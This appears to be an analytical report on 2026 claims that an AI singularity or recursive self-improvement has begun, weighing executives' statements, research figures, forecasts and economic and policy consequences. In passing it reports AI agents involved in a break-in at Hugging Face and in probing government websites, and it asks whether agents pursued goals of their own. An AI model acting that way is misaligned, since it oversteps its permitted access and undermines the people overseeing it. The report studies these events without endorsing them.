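Investigators needed the agents' transcripts to tell whether the agents were pursuing a score or a goal of their own. OpenAI had the transcripts from the start, but the public got no independent account of them until 36 days after the first disclosure. By then, both sides had been arguing for a month about the agents' motives, which neither side could examine.

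### What case reports cannot show

These incidents became well known because they were dramatic, so they don't show how often people misjudge AI. Nobody has counted how many such judgements people have made, and three false alarms would be a far worse record in four judgements than in 4,000. Most of the other judgements were probably too dull to report, such as an engineer correctly tracing odd behaviour to a bug.

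Three false alarms also don't show that the next alarm will be false. After three failures, Yudkowsky's rule for the biased coin would still give the next alarm a 20% chance of being right, which illustrates how little three cases can establish. The figure itself is unreliable, because the rule assumes that every alarm has the same chance of being right, and AI in 2026 is far more capable than in 2022.

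Case reports are even less informative about missed singularities. If people mistook a real one for ordinary progress, it would not appear on any list of famous incidents, at least until much later. A collection of past cases will therefore make false alarms look like the more common mistake, whether or not they are.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Such a log could show how often agents misbehave if it also recorded how many ran without trouble. In the July test, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the main message board, but that proportion is a poor guide to other settings because of the impossible tasks. To measure how often observers are wrong, the log would also need to record what they concluded before anyone investigated.

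## Executives' declarations and expert opinion

Musk and Altman each declared a singularity within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in at Hugging Face. Other executives had begun making similar announcements months earlier, and more followed in the autumn. The executives used similar words to make different claims, and some gave no way to tell whether they were right.

### Six statements from 2026

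On 23 March, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had effectively arrived, as Shivam recounts. The Week reports that Huang has since dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up", which is consistent with his earlier claim because AGI could come without a singularity. But his claim about AGI is hard to check. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, says in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that the term made sense when AI could only play games such as chess and Go. He thinks it means less now that systems are already quite general.

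Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said after Google's developer conference on 20 May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He called recent progress in AI agents a dress rehearsal, implying that the singularity was still to come. Musk, in a post on 22 July, and Altman, on a podcast three days later, spoke of it as already happening.

In October, Google's leaders talked about recursive self-improvement (RSI) instead. According to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in a video published on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". The blogger also reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told investors on 28 October that AI was already speeding up the training and release of Google's models. Pichai expected RSI to speed them up further over the next twelve months.

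| Date | Speaker | Claim | Nearest definition of a singularity | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Huang | AGI is effectively here | None, since AGI is a different milestone | Common mental work that AI can't do |
| 20 May | Hassabis | A singularity is approaching | Unclear | Very little, since he gave no date |
| 22 July | Musk | It has arrived | None given | Nothing, without a definition |
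| 25 July | Altman | It has arrived | Kurzweil's period of very rapid change | Progress falling back to its old pace |
| 14 October | Brin | Google is starting on RSI | An early stage of Good's mechanism | Records showing that Gemini adds little to its successor |
| 28 October | Pichai | RSI will speed up Google's progress within a year | Good's mechanism, in part | No further speed-up by October 2027 |

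Pichai's claim is the easiest to check because it has a date. He qualified it in an interview for Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, saying that AI agents and researchers already worked together in loops on parts of model development, but that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI".

### Altman's essay and his podcast remark

Altman had described the singularity much more carefully a year earlier. He opened his essay "The Gentle Singularity", published in June 2025, by claiming that humanity had already passed the event horizon and that takeoff had started. He wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps people to do AI research, which he distinguished from an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. On the podcast, he dropped the qualification. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) presents the remark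 as a claim that AI can now improve itself and may be difficult to control fully, but the words it quotes are vaguer. Altman said that he and his colleagues were living through a moment they used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that he expected it to be "hugely positive".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that Altman believes the threshold has been met. He points to Altman's remark in June 2026 that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, 20 months after the podcast. If a singularity requires AI to do most of the work of building its successors, Altman's timetable contradicts his declaration.

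There is no contradiction if Altman meant the gradual process described in his essay, which can begin while people still do most of the research. But in that case his declaration should hardly change anyone's estimate, because someone who wrote in 2025 that takeoff had started would probably say something similar in 2026 whether or not anything important had changed.

### The replies

Most of the experts who answered Altman and Musk disagreed with them, for reasons that depend on different definitions of the singularity. Yampolskiy told Business Insider that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". The intervals between model releases illustrate his point. According to Forbes figures that Shivam cites, Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's next frontier model followed 186 days later, and the one after that took only 73. Each interval is less than half the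 one before, as would happen with hyperbolic growth. But the average in 2026 was about 60 days, so the intervals have nearly stopped shrinking. A company can also shorten the intervals by releasing smaller improvements more often.

The economist Ajay Agrawal, of the University of Toronto, argued that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they show comes from the people who set their objectives. This is a strong objection to Musk and Altman if a singularity requires machines with goals of their own, but Good's mechanism does not require them. Bostrom's objection is more directly about self-improvement. He sees only its "first stirrings" because current systems can't keep learning from experience, and he compares using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

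Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. This is fair to Musk but less fair to Altman, whose essay at least described a process. Marcus also argued that technology had not escaped human control, because people could "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and failed to do so mainly out of greed. A company could probably shut down its own models, but it is less clear that the whole industry could. In July, more than 1,100 researchers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If he is right, people may be unable to agree to stop AI development even if they are able to stop it.

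Barrat was the only person who agreed with Altman among those who replied to Business Insider. He argued that people had already lost control of AI. His argument supports a definition of the singularity based on control, but it does not address how fast AI is improving.

A clearer definition would not end the argument over whether a singularity has begun. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026), two South African experts, Benjamin Rosman and Steven Sidley, agree on the test for a singularity, but Sidley thinks it has begun and Rosman does not. Their disagreement must therefore be about what AI is doing or how to apply the test.

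### Google's statements and its own figures

Google is a rare case where an executive's remarks can be compared with his company's data. In the same week as Brin's video, Google DeepMind published a safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, the model he was discussing. DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and rated the risk of such acceleration as low for now. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) compares the video with the report.

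DeepMind surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists for the report and examined how staff used AI. AI wrote more than 75% of production code. The share of code submissions that staff handed over completely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but people still had to correct about 88% of changes. People were also still essential to choose research directions, design experiments and work out why training had gone wrong.

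DeepMind tracks progress with an internal index of 92 tests. Since April 2026, the index has risen by 0.118 points a month, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference is not statistically significant, so it could be chance. But the result doesn't rule out an acceleration, because 30% is close to the low end of what METR considered plausible at Anthropic. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power, not to help from AI.

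Brin and DeepMind can both be right, because Gemini can help to build the next Gemini without making the whole process noticeably faster, for instance if staff spend the time they save on checking its code. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis as head of DeepMind in August, went further than the October report in an interview published on 29 November. He attributed part of the recent gains in Gemini's abilities to RSI, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). His claim seems to conflict with the report, and it is harder to assess because he gave no figure for RSI's contribution.

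### What researchers say when asked

A survey can reach researchers who don't give interviews, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely an argument about an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A slim majority gave it at least about an even chance.

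This result is often less relevant than it seems. The question assumes that AI already does nearly all research, so a respondent who expects that to happen in 2100, or never, could still agree with the argument. The question also concerns technology in general, so someone could reject the argument and still expect AI software to improve explosively.

The Russian article also describes interviews, published in October by the consultancy Gladstone AI, with specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who expected events much sooner. They thought full RSI would begin within 3 to 12 months, or even earlier, unless governments intervened. These specialists know more about unreleased models than most of the researchers in the 2023 survey. But people who agree to discuss the dangers of AI with a consultancy may be more worried than their colleagues, and their estimate is hard to reconcile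 with Pichai's "pretty far".

### The forecasters who changed their minds

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates AI research by 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleagues later delayed their forecast for fully automated coding to the early 2030s. The project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) concluded that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all, unless people deliberately slowed AI development.

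They forecast two milestones. The first, a *superhuman AI researcher*, is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The second, a *top-expert-dominating AI*, is better than the best human experts at virtually every task. They give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

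METR's report on Anthropic influenced them most. They calculated from its estimates that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
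|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research is worth doing | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's help to researchers per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

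The close agreement between the dates is less impressive than it looks, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic, and two can draw on staff's estimates of their own productivity, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The last method also relies on a model that gave less than a 4% chance to an event that happened. The model may be wrong, and selecting the runs that match the event does not fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and say they reached no strong conclusions.

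The forecast also depends on METR's central figures. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up was 1.3 instead of 2. If AI caused the same share of that smaller speed-up, its contribution would be about 1.2, which would be much less surprising under the model.

According to therandomarchivist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also brought his forecast for full RSI forward, from 2028 to 2027, on 12 October, before METR's report. He had worried that AI could become excellent at coding without learning which experiments were worth running, but a test called TasteVal suggested that it was learning this. AI's performance was doubling about every three months by a measure based on the computing power spent on experiments, but only every 14.6 months by a stricter measure, the quality of the final result on a fixed budget.

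Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* reports that METR's findings and AI's recent results in mathematics influenced him. He said that a single month's discoveries would have made for a very productive decade, and that the same could happen in AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, similarly argues that AI research, like mathematics, contains many easy discoveries that a persistent machine could find.

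### Objections to the new forecasts

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post, but he thinks forecasters have drawn too much from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI will automate that research soon. They doubt that a superhuman AI researcher could quickly master everything else, because it would need data from fields where results are slow to collect or hard to judge. METR's report contains no evidence on this, so it gives them little reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments caused part of Anthropic's acceleration, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out.

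The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have a more general reason for doubt. According to Noahpinion, they found that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last, even as progress accelerated. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

In mid-November, OpenAI published research on its own progress, using a metric similar to the one behind METR's headline figure. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the research found only a small increase in pace, although many OpenAI employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and that real work is messier. Naam compared forecasts with OpenAI's records of the tasks its AI completed 80%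 of the time. Between June and October, the length of those tasks grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's time-horizon trend predicted.

Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Lifland and colleagues rely mostly on Anthropic. AI research could be accelerating sharply at one laboratory and only slightly at two others, so both could be right about the companies they studied.

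### How much weight to give testimony

Executives see models that nobody outside their companies can test, but they also have a financial interest in what people believe about those models. Altman's company needs investors, and ABC News notes that the stock market has come to rely on AI spending. This interest doesn't always lead them to exaggerate. Pichai plays down full RSI even though Google is a major investor in Anthropic, which might gain from excitement about it.

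Company leaders' record of predicting AI progress is better than critics often assume. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months generally took one to three times as long. If the same is true of the specialists whom Gladstone interviewed, full RSI would begin between early 2027 and late 2029. However, Todd scored predictions of what AI could do, and accuracy about that doesn't show that someone can predict whether self-improvement will sustain itself.

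A company's declaration is more informative if the company defined its terms beforehand and has something to lose by making it. In November, according to therandomarchivist, OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, the lower of the two thresholds in its policy. In one test, the model cut the time needed to train a small language model by about 43%. OpenAI also tightened its security. The classification is a much smaller claim than Altman's podcast remark, but OpenAI had written down what "High" meant more than a year earlier. Christiano's warning is also somewhat more informative because he called for a pause that would hurt the company whose foundation he helps to direct.

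Academics outside the companies, such as Russell, generally have less to gain from a particular answer, but they also have less inside information. Their arguments are strongest when they don't depend on it, as when Russell compared Altman's statements with each other.

The November forecasts provide less independent support than the number of forecasters suggests, because most of them were reacting to the same report, whose most important evidence Anthropic had redacted. They also belong to a small community. Mother Jones mentions that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and that one co-author of METR's report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. None of this makes the report wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says he thinks the forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies were already describing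 the acceleration. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

People will eventually be able to score these forecasts, but perhaps not decisively. Suppose Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three and a sceptic puts it at 5%. The sceptic then gives a 95% chance that it won't arrive, and Christiano gives 67%. If it doesn't arrive, an observer who began by trusting them equally should put only about 59% on the sceptic's view. If it does, the observer should put about 87% on Christiano's. A year without superintelligence would therefore not refute him. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies don't deliberately slow down, so nobody will be able to score them if companies do.

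### Words and facts

Much of the argument in July was about definitions. Altman and Russell seem to agree that AI was not yet doing most of OpenAI's research, but they differ over whether a singularity can begin before that happens. The same problem arose in November, when Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee known as roon complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

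The dispute over the November forecasts is mostly about facts. Tadepalli accepts the AI Futures Project's two milestones and disputes how quickly the second would follow the first. Naam and Lifland disagree about whether AI's success on benchmarks carries over to real research. Agreeing on a definition of "singularity" would not settle either question, or explain why Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace on one index while OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar one.

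## Economic and political consequences of a wrong verdict

Companies, investors and governments that wait for forecasters to agree are still making a decision. Someone who thinks a singularity is unlikely may still be right to prepare for one, if preparing takes few resources and being unprepared would be very harmful.

### When to act

Let *p* be the probability that a singularity has begun, and suppose that a government is considering a precaution. If it acts and there is no singularity, it bears a cost, C_false. If it does nothing and there is one, it bears a different cost, C_missed. Acting is better on average when p · C_missed is greater than (1 − p) · C_false, or

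p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed singularity costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the government should act once the probability of a singularity exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The last column of the table shows how strong a sign the government needs before acting if it initially puts that probability at 5%. A sign's strength is how many times more likely it is to appear with a singularity than without one.

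| A miss costs | Act above | Strength of sign needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same as a false alarm | 50% | 19 |
| 4 times as much | 20% | 4.75 |
| 20 times as much | 4.8% | No sign needed |
| 100 times as much | 1% | No sign needed |

People who interpret the evidence in the same way can therefore make opposite decisions. In the earlier example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis raised the probability of a singularity from 5% to about 17%. At that probability, someone who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm should still hold back, while someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad should act, and already had reason to at 5%.

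A low threshold produces many false alarms. An official who acts whenever the probability reaches 5% will be wrong about 19 times in 20, even if the policy is sensible. Voters may not forgive so many false alarms, and if they stop listening to warnings, C_false should include that loss.

C_missed should include only the net harm that the precaution would have prevented. Suppose that a pause in AI development does 1 unit of harm whether or not a singularity has begun, and that an unchecked singularity does 21. If the pause prevents all the harm from the singularity, it reduces total harm by 20 units and the threshold is about 5%. If it prevents only a tenth, it reduces total harm by 1.1 units and the threshold rises to about 48%. So a person can take the danger seriously and still oppose a pause because they don't expect it to work.

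The losses from a wrong verdict also fall on different people. Suppose a company would lose 1 unit from a needless pause and 5 from a missed singularity, while the world as a whole would lose 2 units from the pause and 100 from the miss. Pausing is then in the company's interest only if the probability of a singularity is above about 17%, but in the world's interest above about 2%. Between those figures, the company benefits from continuing even though the world would be better off if it paused.

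The rule is less helpful when someone treats extinction as an almost infinite loss. The threshold then falls almost to zero, and any hint of a singularity seems to justify any precaution. But some precautions, such as attacking another country's data centres, could themselves cause a catastrophe, so C_false may be enormous too. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting a month for better evidence, which is valuable if progress is steady but much less so if each doubling is faster than the last.

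### The contract clause about AGI

For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) explains that under the original terms, Microsoft could lose some of those rights if OpenAI declared that it had. AGI is not a singularity, but the clause shows how money can give companies opposing interests in a verdict that nobody knows how to reach. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it.

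In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft (2025) announced the agreement without defining AGI or specifying what evidence the panel would consider. Six months later, the companies changed the terms again (OpenAI, 2026).

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Until 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, but not exclusive |
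| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | A share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Effect of an AGI verdict | Ends the revenue share and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | None on the licence or the payments |

According to Exame, the panel no longer has a role and OpenAI has no duty to announce AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate reason for the new talks was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon. The companies may therefore not have intended to avoid an argument about AGI, but they avoided one by replacing a milestone that people could dispute with dates and a maximum payment.

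The 2025 agreement already included a more practical trigger, which limited Microsoft according to how much computing power its models used if it pursued AGI itself with OpenAI's technology. Computing power is a poor measure of intelligence, but both companies can count it. Anyone writing a contract or a law about a singularity must likewise choose whether to tie it to the event they care about or to a proxy they can measure.

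Altman declared the singularity three months after the clause disappeared. By then, neither that declaration nor a claim to have built AGI could change what OpenAI owed Microsoft. The declaration therefore carried less risk, though this doesn't show why he made it.

### Share prices and their causes

Share prices react to AI news within minutes. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, which cut the company's value by nearly $600 billion. The usual explanation is that investors feared AI would need fewer of Nvidia's chips, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a strong model cheaply. Public attention seems to have moved the price as much as new information did, since DeepSeek had released the model a week earlier and had published the low training cost of its predecessor in December. The shares recovered about half of the loss the next day, and companies went on buying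 more chips.

That fall reflected a judgement about demand for chips, not about whether AI was improving itself. The fall in software shares in February 2026, after Anthropic released tools that let Claude do legal and other office work, did not reflect a judgement about self-improvement either. Investors can expect AI to replace a software product without expecting a singularity.

The Nasdaq index fell by 5.5% on 5 November 2026, its worst day in 19 months. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) attributes the fall to Democratic gains in the midterm elections, which made investors expect tougher scrutiny of AI and delays to data centres. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm* (2026) adds rising interest rates, worries about debt and a weak forecast from the chipmaker Qualcomm. On the same day, METR published its finding that Anthropic's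 progress had roughly doubled in pace, so someone could mistake the fall for a sign that investors had recognised the start of an intelligence explosion.

To isolate the effect of one piece of news, economists usually compare a share's actual movement with the movement they would expect from the market as a whole:

unexplained move = actual move − β × market move

Here β measures how strongly the share normally responds to the market. Nvidia fell by 9% on 5 November and its rival AMD by 17%. If β were 1.5 for both, the market's fall would account for about 8.3 percentage points of each drop, leaving less than one point unexplained for Nvidia and almost nine for AMD. The unexplained part could have several causes, and the calculation doesn't show why the whole market fell. A better test would be whether prices moved in the minutes after METR's report appeared, before other news could affect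 them.

It is also unclear which way Nvidia's share price should move. Faster AI research might increase demand for chips, which would raise it, or bring stricter regulation, which would lower it. An observer who would accept either a rise or a fall as confirmation has not tested anything. Andrews and Farboodi's study of bond yields was more informative because it compared 30 model releases with other dates.

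These falls show that beliefs about AI can change the value of companies by hundreds of billions of dollars in a day. But no one has isolated a market reaction to a false alarm about a singularity, so these falls are not a measure of what one would cost.

### Anthropic's share offering

On 19 November 2026, two weeks after METR's report, Anthropic became the first major AI laboratory to list its own shares on a stock exchange. According to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), the company raised $107.3 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale. The IPO price was $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued.

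Anthropic's registration statement with the US securities regulator describes self-improvement as both a plan and a risk. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* identifies "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning that models could pass on flaws to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly.

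Anthropic later added stronger language. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه* reports that the company said in an amended filing that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, though it had not classified any current model as having done so. The company also acknowledged that it had recognised one large acceleration only after it had happened, and that this could happen again. This matters for anyone worried about missing a singularity, because the company has far better records than outsiders do.

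In its amended filing, Anthropic does not promise investors full recursive self-improvement. It said it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, and it committed to keeping people involved in its research for the foreseeable future. "Closing the loop" therefore seems to mean automating much more of the work while people remain involved.

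A filing deserves more weight than a podcast remark because investors can sue over false statements in it. But its risk section describes what could go wrong, partly so that shareholders can't later say they weren't warned. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that these lists of risks are commonly very long. Listing self-improvement shows that Anthropic considered it possible and important, not that the company thought it likely.

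The share price is no clearer as a verdict, because the probability it implies depends on what the company would be worth without a singularity. Suppose the company would be worth $10 trillion after one. If it would otherwise be worth $1.42 trillion, as the financial data firm PitchBook estimated, a price of $1.75 trillion implies a probability of about 4%. If it would otherwise be worth $1 trillion, the same price implies about 8%, and if it would otherwise be worth $1.75 trillion, the price implies zero. The calculation also leaves out any singularity that kills everyone, because, as Zvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would then perform identically.

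Many buyers weren't expressing a view about AI. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds, which buy shares automatically, would take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. One analyst suggested that some other investors were buying because they didn't want to miss out.

Spending commitments show more directly what a wrong verdict could cost. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and it can't cancel most of the contracts. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic could therefore pay the cloud bills without explosive growth, but it would have little left for anything else. Its total computing commitments are nearly $900 billion. Anthropic hasn't yet suffered a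 loss from misjudging demand, but if demand fell well short of its expectations, it would have to pay for chips it didn't need. If demand surged and it had bought too few, it could lose customers to a rival.

### Who gains from a declaration or a denial

Sceptics say AI companies warn about self-improvement because it helps them raise money. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to sell shares. A columnist in the Miami Herald wrote that the safety message and the company's growth "run on the same calendar". Salvaggio also mentions the planned share sale alongside METR's estimate of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research.

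The warning did coincide with Anthropic's path to the stock market, but the timing is weak evidence of a motive. That path took more than five months, and the company often publishes research, so it would almost certainly have issued some warning during that time even if nobody there had thought about investors. Anthropic's June article, *When AI builds itself*, also said of full self-improvement that "we are not there yet" and that it was not inevitable. A company trying only to excite investors could have left out both caveats.

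Warnings can also put investors off. The State of AI, a little-known website, argues that no bank arranging such a large share sale would want headlines about one of Anthropic's alignment leaders saying there was no plan. Its explanation is that Anthropic recruits people who take the risk of extinction seriously, and some of them speak out. Both explanations could be partly right. A claim that AI is about to become extremely powerful attracts investors, while a claim that it may be uncontrollable could frighten them. Zvi thinks the filing plays down the danger, as we would expect if Anthropic also thought such warnings could frighten investors.

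The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* quotes the historian Margaret O'Mara, who says AI companies are unusual in calling their technology both world-changing and dangerous. During the dotcom boom, companies could promise investors "big, safe growth". Sellers in past booms had little reason to advertise danger, so it is harder to infer AI companies' motives from those booms.

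A declaration can also shift blame. Riemer and Peter complained that descriptions of the Hugging Face attack did this. Altman made his declaration four days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but no public evidence shows that he made it to deflect criticism.

Denials can be just as self-serving. The fall on 5 November suggests that investors fear stricter regulation, so an executive who announced that AI was improving itself could reduce the value of their own company. A laboratory near one of its safety thresholds also has a reason to deny crossing it, because crossing it would mean extra precautions. METR's complaint that Anthropic's public risk report understated its acceleration is equally consistent with this incentive and with honest caution about uncertain figures.

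A useful check is to compare what a company tells investors with what it tells regulators. If it tells both the same thing, its motives matter less, but if it tells investors that self-improvement is imminent and regulators that it is remote, at least one account is misleading.

### When a government changes the word

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order's text, as published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in reports, letters, websites and other non-statutory documents. It doesn't require them to rewrite old regulations or contracts.

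The order defines "Super Intelligence" as anything that already counts as artificial intelligence under federal law, according to the clause quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, which would include a program that recommends films. Superintelligence under this definition has existed for decades, so the order gives no evidence about a singularity, even though its title sounds like an official declaration that superintelligence has arrived.

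The order also told the president's science adviser to propose a definition for Congress to enact. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the deadline as 60 days, which fell on 28 November. The proposal has to consider whether the new definition should replace the existing one for artificial intelligence. Congress has not made this change, but if it adopted a definition that required a system to outperform people and substituted the new term throughout existing laws, rules that now cover ordinary AI might stop applying to it.

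Hindustan Times reports that the change was meant to improve public opinion of AI. In a poll it cites, 71% of people wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. A government can adopt the language of a singularity for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Counts of official mentions of "superintelligence", whether by historians or search engines, will show a sudden jump in late 2026, but it would be a mistake to read this as a change in the technology.

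Two agreements that month used the same term. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed a separate accord on the day of the order. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditors could eventually help establish whether AI is accelerating its own development, but signing the accord did not imply that anyone thought it was.

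A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, along with a channel for discussing AI incidents. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The different names are harmless while both sides know they are discussing the same technology, but they could cause a misunderstanding in a crisis if an American official used "Super Intelligence" for an ordinary AI system and a Chinese official took the words literally. No such misunderstanding is known to have happened, and a shared glossary would make one less likely.

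### Preparing for a slowdown and pausing

In the July letter on pacing the frontier, AI researchers asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development but avoided asking for a verdict on whether a singularity had begun. Shivam explains that governments would use these measures only if automated research started to compound faster than institutions could track it.

This follows the decision rule well. Drafting laws and training inspectors costs little, so a government could justify both even if the alarm is probably false. Halting AI development throughout the industry would cost far more and should need stronger evidence. The weak point is the trigger, because institutions would have to notice that research had become too fast for them to track, and Anthropic's experience suggests that even a laboratory may notice late. A measurable trigger would work better, such as a stated rise in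 the pace of progress that lasts for several months.

In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of other leading laboratories supported him. But Anthropic won't slow down alone. According to Zvi, the company commits in its filing to accepting outside evaluators but says the rest of the plan has to cover the whole industry. Under the rule, a pause by one company prevents little of the damage if its competitors continue, so only a very high probability of danger would justify it. A joint pause could be worthwhile at a much lower probability. The same argument gives every company a defensible reason to wait for the others.

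OpenAI did pause some of its work voluntarily. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It paused training again in September after its agents had probed government websites, the Associated Press reported. Both times the company wanted to fix specific faults it had found in its controls, and neither pause depended on a judgement that a singularity had begun. Such pauses are easier to justify than a general halt, because the danger is known and the company can say what has to change before work resumes.

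The pauses do not show how much harm a longer halt would do. A few weeks' delay to one company's models is small compared with stopping the industry for a year, which could delay medical research and leave expensive chips idle. It could also give an advantage to any country that didn't take part. Those who favour a halt have to argue that a miss would be worse than these harms, and that the halt would prevent it.

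### Attacking a rival by mistake

The most damaging false alarm would be about another country. If a government believed that a rival was about to gain a superintelligence, and with it permanent military superiority, it might attack before that happened.

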